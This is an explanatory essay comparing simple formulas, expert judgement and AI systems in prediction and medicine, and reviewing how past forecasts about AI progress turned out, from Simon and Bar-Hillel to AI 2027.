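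*The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells a well-known example, a formula that predicts whether a couple is happy from how often they have sex minus how often they argue. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. The samples are tiny, and the formula partly measures unhappiness itself. *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (Bishop and Trout) cites a better example, a formula that accounted for 83 percent of the variation in auction prices of mature Bordeaux wines and did better than expert tasters.

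Equal weights work because the exact weights often matter little. Suppose two factors are unrelated and equally variable, and a higher value of each predicts a higher outcome. If one formula adds them and another counts the first factor twice, the two formulas' scores have a correlation of 0.95. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores line up perfectly, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship between them.) Most of a formula's accuracy therefore comes from the person who chooses the factors and knows whether each one should raise or lower the score.

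Dawes also describes how the Denver police used equal weights to choose a new bullet. Ballistics experts rated how well each bullet would stop a suspect, how badly it would injure him and how much it would endanger bystanders. The formula combined the ratings, but people had to decide that bystanders mattered as much as stopping the suspect.

### Why averages favour the formula

Recht argues that Meehl's result is true almost by definition once everyone agrees to score predictions on average. A common penalty for a forecast is the Brier score, $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Take a group of prisoners with identical records, of whom a share $q$ will reoffend. If a forecaster gives them all the same probability $p$, the average penalty is

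$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best forecast is $q$. If 30 percent reoffend, forecasting 0.3 for everyone gives a penalty of 0.21. An expert with only the same records has no basis for telling these prisoners apart, so varying the forecasts will on average increase the penalty.

This shows that the best possible formula beats the expert, but not that any actual formula does. Burgess's point count was surely not the best possible, and when past cases are few, an expert's general knowledge could be a better guide than a rate calculated from them. The fact that experts so seldom won is therefore still a discovery about people.

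The argument also assumes that the future will resemble the past, but distribution shift can make that false. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. Meehl's claim covered only questions with a few possible answers and facts that a machine could read. He thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions. An expert may also have to collect the facts, for example by noticing a patient's expression.

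### Broken legs and overrides

A person sometimes knows a decisive fact that a formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, so a formula gives a 90 percent chance that he will go this Friday. But he has just broken his leg, and anyone who knows this will sensibly ignore the formula.

Meehl accepted that experts notice such things, but he wanted to check how often they were right when they called a case special. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, overriding the formula helps only if the formula would have been wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. When a formula is right 80 percent of the time, experts must therefore find a group of cases in which it does much worse than usual. A vague feeling that "this one is different" may not identify such a group the way a broken leg does.

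Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this on bail decisions in an American city. The judges saw an algorithm's recommendation, could overrule it, and had information the algorithm did not use, such as details of the current charges and the defendant's mental health. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that they overruled 12 percent of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 percent of recommendations to detain high-risk ones. Misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release.

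About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better, and reported paying more attention to facts the algorithm left out, such as drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic facts such as race. They also released fewer people for a while after hearing a case about an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

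Broken-leg cases exist, but most of these judges could not reliably recognise them. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) reports a similar result from 15 companies that used a test to screen applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with worse employees on average.

Algorithms do not always outperform experts. In a randomised trial of another pretrial risk score, seeing the score did not make a judge's bail decisions more accurate. The researchers estimated that replacing the judge with the score, or with a language model, would have made the decisions worse.

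The example of the broken leg also depends on a formula with fixed inputs. A language model can read a note saying that Glotz has broken his leg and work out how this affects his plans for Friday. People keep this advantage only when they know facts that nobody has told the machine.

### A formula that beats the person it copies

In the studies so far, the formula could learn from past outcomes. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, asked whether a formula could beat an expert if it had learned only from that expert's judgements. He used the answers of 29 clinical psychologists, who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic using the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. Hospitals had already diagnosed each patient as psychotic or neurotic, which gave Goldberg a standard to check against.

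For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the 11 weights that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then used the weights to rate the patients again. Of the 29 formulas, 25 agreed with the diagnoses better than the psychologists they were based on. When Goldberg used only a tenth of the patients to calculate the weights, 72 percent of the formulas were still more accurate than their psychologists on the remaining patients.

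| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Formula copied from a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Best single psychologist | 0.39 |
| Simple formula based on actual diagnoses | 0.44 |

A formula that copies an expert's judgement can be more accurate than the expert because people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same test scores differently on Monday and Friday, and these random variations can only reduce accuracy. The formula always produces the same rating from the same scores.

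Goldberg's figures show how much this matters. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of about 0.77 with those of the copied formula. If everything the formula missed had been useless, the psychologist's correlation with the diagnosis would have been

$$0.31\times0.77\approx0.24$$

The actual figure was 0.28, so the psychologists noticed something useful that the formula left out, but lost more through inconsistency than they gained from it.

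Dawes found that the copied weights did not matter much. On the same patients, formulas with random weights of the correct sign averaged 0.30, and one with equal weights reached 0.34.

Goldberg's result refutes the claim that a machine trained on human judgements can never be better than the people who made them. However, the formula did not improve on the average of all 29 psychologists, because averaging had already removed most of the random error. A formula based on experts' judgements also repeats any mistake they share. If all 29 had wrongly taken a high score on one scale as a sign of psychosis, the formula would have made the same mistake. Formulas based on the actual diagnoses gave the best results.

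The same should hold for language models. Training on text by many people can cancel out some of their individual errors, but not a misconception that most of those people share. To correct a shared misconception, a model needs other evidence, such as the outcomes that reinforcement learning can supply. A language model can also give different answers to the same question, which brings back some of the inconsistency that Goldberg's formulas removed. Averaging several answers reduces this inconsistency.

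### From MYCIN to sepsis alarms

Medical researchers have tested both programs with hand-written rules and programs that learn from data. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s, chose antibiotics for serious infections. It had several hundred hand-written rules, such as one that used a microbe's shape, need for oxygen and reaction to a stain as evidence of its identity.

In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published a test of MYCIN in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. The program and nine people, ranging from Stanford specialists to a medical student, recommended treatment for ten patients with meningitis. Eight outside experts judged the recommendations without knowing who had made them. They rated 65 percent of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for the five specialists on the Stanford faculty and 30 percent for the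 student.

The test was small, and MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was two judgements out of 80. But hand-written rules had matched experts in a narrow field, though the same approach failed at common sense in the Cyc project.

Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. The program had no access to the hospital's records, so a consultation could take half an hour of typing. It covered only a few kinds of infection, and nobody knew who would be legally responsible for its mistakes.

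IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, reached many hospitals in the 2010s on much weaker evidence. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, had trained it. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported from internal IBM documents that the training cases, which ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, were mostly invented patients. In one test case, the patient was already bleeding severely, and Watson recommended a drug that can cause severe bleeding.

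Published studies mostly measured how often Watson agreed with local doctors. It agreed with them on 93 percent of breast cancer patients at one Indian hospital, but on only about half of colon cancer patients at a Korean one. Neither figure shows whether Watson or the doctors were right when they disagreed. Watson had learned from one hospital's preferences rather than from data on which patients survived, so it would have repeated that hospital's errors even if it had copied the preferences perfectly. IBM sold most of its Watson health business in 2022.

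Epic, whose software holds the medical records of much of the United States, sold hospitals a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the program scored the first higher 63 percent of the time. Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent. At the alarm level the researchers tested, the program missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had the condition.

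Another Michigan team, led by Fahad Kamran, found a likely reason in 2024. The program did well when the researchers counted its scores from a patient's whole stay, but little better than chance when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. It had apparently been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

Other medical programs have done well in careful trials. In the Swedish MASAI trial, about 106,000 women had breast screening either in the usual way, with two radiologists reading each scan, or with an AI program that decided which scans needed two readers and marked suspicious areas. In 2025 Kristina Lång and colleagues reported that screening with the program detected 29 percent more cancers and reduced the reading work by 44 percent. Results published in 2026 showed that slightly fewer cancers appeared between screenings in the AI group,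 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. Radiologists still made the decisions, so the trial is evidence for sharing the work between radiologists and a program, not for a program working alone.

### Language models and doctors

Language models now do very well on written cases. In 2025 Google researchers had 20 primary care doctors and a model called AMIE hold typed consultations with actors who played patients in 159 scenarios. Specialists rated AMIE higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 measures. Microsoft reported that its system correctly diagnosed about 85 percent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 doctors averaged 20 percent on cases from the same set. Both comparisons put the doctors at a disadvantage, because few doctors normally consult by typed chat and Microsoft did not let its doctors look anything up or ask a colleague.

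Peter Brodeur, Thomas Buckley and colleagues made a fairer comparison using the records of nearly 80 real emergency patients in Boston. With only the information available when a patient arrived, OpenAI's o1 gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one in about two-thirds of cases, and two experienced doctors did so in about half. All three worked only from text, whereas a doctor in the emergency room can also see and examine the patient.

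Giving a doctor a good model does not guarantee a good result. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases, and half of the doctors had GPT-4 to help. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and the others 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90 percent. The doctors may have ignored good advice, as the weaker bail judges did. Doctors can also trust bad advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, researchers put deliberate errors into some of a model's advice, and the doctors who saw them scored about 73 percent, while those given sound advice scored 85 percent.

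Members of the public had similar trouble. In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave almost 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where they should go for help. The models tested, all from 2024, named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time when they received the full description. People who consulted the same models did so less than 35 percent of the time, which was no better than people who used search engines or any other source they chose. Those using the models often left out important details or did not act on a correct suggestion. A model's high score on written cases therefore does not show that it can find out what is wrong with a person who doesn't know which facts matter.

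The best evidence from ordinary practice comes from a 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. Independent doctors found that clinicians made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors when a model checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. OpenAI had an interest in this result, and the study did not show that patients recovered better.

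Recht warns that relying too much on mechanical rules erodes expertise. In 2025, researchers in Poland reported that doctors who had got used to AI during colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22 percent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28 percent before the AI was introduced. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused part of the drop. If the effect is real, comparisons between doctors and machines will increasingly favour machines partly because the doctors are getting worse.

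### Outcomes that are hard for anyone to predict

A program can also fail at a task because the outcome depends on things nobody could know. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams of researchers tried to predict six outcomes for American children at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine.

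The organisers scored each entry on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen, using

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is what happened, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction and $\bar y$ is the average outcome in the training data. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple formula with four factors that an expert had chosen.

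The teams had outcomes for only about 2,100 families and 13,000 possible factors to consider, so the challenge did not test complex models under ideal conditions. But very different methods made large errors on the same children, which suggests that the main problem was missing information or luck. For example, data collected by age nine cannot include an illness at age 12. No social workers took part, so the results don't show whether people would have done better, but the history of clinical prediction gives little reason to expect it.

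### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments compare how well people and machines predict events in politics, economics and other areas. The answers can't have leaked, because nobody knows them yet. Forecasters can use any information they find, including unusual facts that a formula would not take into account.

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, a continuing test of this kind. It uses Brier scores, where lower is better and answering 50 percent to every question would score 0.25. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, averaged 0.081. The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. By extending the trend, the institute estimated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so its score is a poor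 guide to what models released in 2026 can do.

Systems built around language models have done well against amateur forecasters. One from Mantic, a British company, came eighth out of more than 500 entrants in the summer 2025 cup held by the forecasting site Metaculus. In February 2026 *The Atlantic* reported that a newer version had come fourth in the autumn cup. But Metaculus's team of professional forecasters beat the best programs in every quarterly contest the site held from mid-2024 to mid-2025.

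Luck matters a lot over a few dozen questions. If the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores typically varies by 0.15 from one question to the next, its average over 60 questions has a standard error of about 0.02. That is as large as the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters, so a single cup cannot establish which of two good forecasters is better. Some programs in ForecastBench also see the current price on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome. That price combines many people's judgements, much as the average of Goldberg's 29 psychologists did, so part of these programs' accuracy comes from the people who placed the bets.

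## Past forecasts of what machines would and would not do

Questions in forecasting tournaments usually resolve within months. Many forecasts about AI took decades to resolve, but enough have now done so to show where people promised too much and where they ruled out too much.

### Four predictions for 1967

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, told operations researchers at a banquet in Pittsburgh that machines that think, learn and create already existed. He had prepared the address with Allen Newell, and it was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show that they had little evidence for this. One program could tell a letter A from an O, another designed small electric motors, and Simon and Newell's own program searched for proofs in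 logic. Simon admitted that successful programs of this kind were still "very few", but he made four predictions for the next ten years.

| Prediction for 1967 | When it came true |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | 1997, if beating the champion in a match counts |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1996 or 2026, depending on what counts as important |
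| Critics will accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about programs | Not yet |

In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open for about 60 years. But people had posed the question, and few mathematicians outside the field cared about it. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture in 2026 is a stronger candidate for an important mathematical result by a machine. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for real Bach, but the listeners were not a panel of critics, and the program worked by recombining Bach's own music. Psychologists write computer models but still state most of their theories in words.

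Simon and Newell also wrongly expected progress to come from heuristics, rules of thumb that researchers would discover by studying how people solve problems. EQP and Deep Blue relied mainly on fast search, and the language models of 2026 rely mainly on training.

Some enthusiasts have credited machines with discoveries that people had already made. Dreyfus (1965) reports in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that the cyberneticist Ross Ashby praised a program for a new proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, which he thought the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Pappus had published the proof around the year 300. An OpenAI manager made much the same mistake in 2025 by announcing that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems.

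### Two later promises

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason, converse and translate. The engineers chose logic programming, in which people state facts and rules and the machine draws conclusions from them. They aimed to make at least 100 million inferences a second by running many processors in parallel, compared with about 100,000 on an ordinary workstation of the time.

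By 1992 the project had spent more than 50 billion yen and its prototypes had roughly reached that speed, but they could not hold a conversation. The main obstacle was that people still had to write down the facts and rules, as they did for Cyc, rather than slow inference. Language models later avoided this problem by learning from text. They run on thousands of processors in parallel, so the Japanese engineers were right about the hardware, although the processors multiply numbers instead of applying rules of logic.

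In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American programs had offered a record 1,208 radiology training places that year, that vacancies were at an all-time high, and that radiologists earned \$520,000 on average, 48 percent more than in 2015. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

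Hinton's forecast about images was partly right. The program in the Swedish breast-screening trial cut radiologists' reading work by nearly half but did not replace them. His advice about training was wrong because reading images is only part of the job. Mousa cites a study in which it took 36 percent of radiologists' time. If a perfect program did all of that work instantly, the same staff could handle $1/0.64\approx1.56$ times as many patients, and cheaper scans might well increase demand by more than that. Specialist training also takes about five years in the United States, so today's shortage would be worse if hospitals had followed his advice.

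### The box in the pen

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated Russian into English. According to Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. The demonstration still made the front pages and led people to expect high-quality automatic translation soon. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had worked on the problem at MIT, tried to end these hopes. Asia Times (2020) notes that he had always favoured a partnership between machines and human translators.

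Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, uses a very short story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Most languages have different words for a writing pen and a playpen, so a translator must decide which one the writer means. The argument then goes like this:

1. Readers choose the playpen because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are.
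2. The surrounding text does not give these sizes, so a program that examines only the text cannot choose correctly except by luck or by a rule made up for this one sentence.
3. To handle all such sentences, a machine would need a universal encyclopedia and the ability to draw conclusions from it. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end.
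4. Nobody can supply a machine with all this, so fully automatic translation of high quality is out of reach.

The first step is right, and Bar-Hillel also saw why simpler methods would fail. A program that chose the meaning of "pen" from the words near it would get "The pen was in the inkstand" right. But it would choose the same meaning in "The inkstand was in the pen", which has the same words but uses "pen" to mean an enclosure.

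According to the Asia Times account, events seemed to confirm his prediction for the next 30 years. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the American government, reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. The government then drastically cut funding for machine translation. ALPAC's judgement of the systems of its time was fair.

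The obstacle was real, but step 4 assumed that people would have to supply the knowledge by hand. From around 1990, researchers trained programs on large collections of texts and their human translations. Neural networks took over in the 2010s, and language models in the 2020s. Current models easily choose the playpen. This famous sentence may have been in their training data, but the Winograd puzzles about trophies and suitcases require the same kind of knowledge, and language models had mastered those by 2019. In effect, everything people had already written served as the encyclopedia, and nobody had to prepare it for machines.

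The mathematician Warren Weaver suggested in 1949 that a machine could work out a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel answered that this works only for an intelligent reader, who brings knowledge to the text. He was right about the programs of 1960, but a trained model also brings knowledge to the text, and it works out a word's meaning from the surrounding words as Weaver hoped.

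Bar-Hillel was right that high-quality automatic translation would not arrive in the foreseeable future, but wrong that no "imaginable" program could interpret his sentence. It is less clear that machines have met his full standard, which was work as good as a qualified translator's without human correction. The 2024 report of WMT, the leading annual translation contest, is subtitled "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet". Results are worse in languages with little written text. Many professional translators now correct machine drafts, which is close to the partnership he recommended. According to Time's *Translation Trouble*, he had also given up all hope of an acceptable machine translation of real literature, and translators still disagree about whether he was right.

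### What Dreyfus wrote about chess

In 1965, Hubert Dreyfus wrote that a ten-year-old novice had beaten a particular chess program in October 1960. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can’t do (but we might do with it)*, trace how this report of a single game became a claim about all future computers. In the popular version, Dreyfus said no computer could beat a ten-year-old at chess, and then lost to a computer himself. *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com, repeats the first half of that story.

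In 1967 Hubert Dreyfus lost a chess game to MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. Dreyfus described himself as a rank amateur, according to *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017). Seymour Papert, who arranged the game, says that a computing newsletter printed the moves alongside Dreyfus's remark that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction, and the remark's present tense supports him.

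But elsewhere in the same paper, Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas and predicted that significant progress in two of them would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer. He put chess in one of those two, under the label "uncomputable games". Deep Blue was a digital computer, so this prediction failed. The day after its victory, Dreyfus said on television that he had always accepted that computers could in principle play world-champion chess. Martin and Williams find some support for this in his earlier statement that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit. His doubts were about what would work in practice.

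Dreyfus had better reasons than the popular story suggests. Martin and Williams reconstruct them as an argument by elimination. A program could examine every possible game, but chess has about $10^{120}$ of them. It could use a mathematical shortcut, as programs do in nim, a game in which players take turns removing matches from one of several rows and whoever takes the last match wins. With rows of 3, 4 and 5 matches, you write the numbers in binary as 011, 100 and 101 and count the ones in each column. You win by always leaving an even count in every column, so here you take two matches from the first row, leaving 001, 100 and 101. Nobody knows such a rule for chess. The remaining option was to examine only promising moves. Dreyfus thought that experts recognise these by a trained perception of the whole board, and that nobody could turn this perception into rules.

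Dreyfus underestimated what ordinary search could do. Papert gives 30 as a plausible number of legal moves in a chess position. Looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, then means examining about $30^6$, or 729 million, positions. That was hopeless in 1965, but Deep Blue later examined about 200 million positions a second. Programs can also skip many moves without risk of missing a good one. Once a program has found a safe move, and then sees that it would lose its queen to one reply to a second move, it can reject the second move without examining the other replies. In the best case, this reduces the number of positions in a search $n$ moves deep from about $30^n$ to about $30^{n/2}$, so the program can look twice as far ahead in the same time. Papert complained in 1968 that Dreyfus never asked whether a computer a thousand or a million times larger might do better.

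Martin and Williams emphasise another part of Deep Blue, a store of 700,000 grandmaster games. If a position had occurred in one of them, the program gave extra credit to moves that strong players had chosen and won with. It therefore used expert judgement that no expert had put into rules, an option Dreyfus had not considered. That is a good point, but their comparison of the store to an early large language model goes too far. The store could help only with positions that had already occurred, mostly near the start of a game, whereas a trained model can respond to new ones.

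Deep Blue therefore bypassed the skill Dreyfus described. AlphaZero came closer to acquiring it, since its network picked out promising moves so well that the program examined only about a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish.

### Counting the forecasts

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The dates often differed by 50 years or more. About a third of the predictions attributed to experts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did a similar share of the others. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed the same pattern. The paper found no support for a popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths.

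Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and many people have quoted this. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered that it rests on a mistake with a spreadsheet, which both authors acknowledge. The column they had read as "is this person an expert?" recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. Some people, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong then recalculated the results by profession:

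| Group | Human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although each contains few predictions. The figures don't show which group is right. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, and AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the early 1970s did not expect human-level AI within 40 years, but the database counted his whole survey as a single prediction.

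Armstrong and Sotala give a good reason to distrust all such dates. Experts judge well when they get quick feedback, but someone who predicts human-level AI in 20 years gets none for 20 years. They also think the results of steady work are much easier to predict than the arrival of a new idea. Bar-Hillel could have estimated how long it would take to compile a larger dictionary, but not when somebody would find a way to translate without the encyclopedia he thought machines needed.

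### Forecasts that came due in 2025

More recent forecasts have been specific enough to check. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far exceed people. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that its dates were close to what the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought most likely when they began writing.

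AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the things it could measure ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. If that continued, an event the scenario places two years after its start would take a little over three. One of the graders says in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario. AI Futures Project was grading its own work, and the scenario's early events are also its least dramatic.

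Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, from 2021, did very well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author helped write the scenario, says he got nearly everything right about the following years. Among the exceptions, he expected a wave of AI propaganda that did not come, and he expected machines to first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but they did so by late 2022. However, many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers remember Kokotajlo's post because it turned out well.

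Others were much too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and rates it mostly false. It also lists a forecaster who gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. No model did, but OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof a little over eight months after the deadline.

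The Forecasting Research Institute, by contrast, found forecasts that underestimated progress. In 2022 it asked forecasters how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters said 2.3 percent and AI experts said 8.6 percent, and two companies' systems did it in July 2025. In 2026 the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. Yet Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that a different group of forecasters slightly overestimated 2025 benchmark results, and it advises them not to change their views much. Recent progress has therefore been slower than one of the boldest scenarios but faster than many experts expected.

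### Why the record is hard to read

A prediction that machines will never do something can be proved wrong but not proved right, unless it sets a deadline. "No machine will ever translate well" becomes false on the day a machine does it, and remains unsettled until then. A list of settled predictions of this kind would therefore contain only failures, however sensible the sceptics had been. Promises without a deadline, such as "machines will one day do everything", can never be proved wrong.

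People also change the goals they set for machines. After Deep Blue's win, the philosopher Daniel Dennett accused sceptics of starting to move the goalposts. Enthusiasts change goals too. Masterman (1959), who led a language research group in Cambridge, answered Bar-Hillel by defending translation that was "reasonably idiomatic" instead of high-quality. Changing a goal can be reasonable. Before 1997, many people thought a machine would have to be generally intelligent to beat the world chess champion, and Deep Blue's win showed that chess was a poor test of general intelligence.

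Success at one task is also weak evidence about the next. The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the Moon. Bar-Hillel similarly thought that the last 20 percent of the work on machine translation would take many times the effort of the first 80. Both were right about the methods they criticised, and researchers overcame the obstacles mostly by changing methods. This weakens the argument that no machine can do something because nobody can write down the rules for it. It does not show that researchers will always find a new method, or that anyone will be able to afford it.

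Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists, who spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold because they did not know that chemistry cannot do it. In 2025 physicists at CERN reported that they had turned lead into gold in their accelerator by knocking protons out of lead nuclei, producing 29 trillionths of a gram over about four years.
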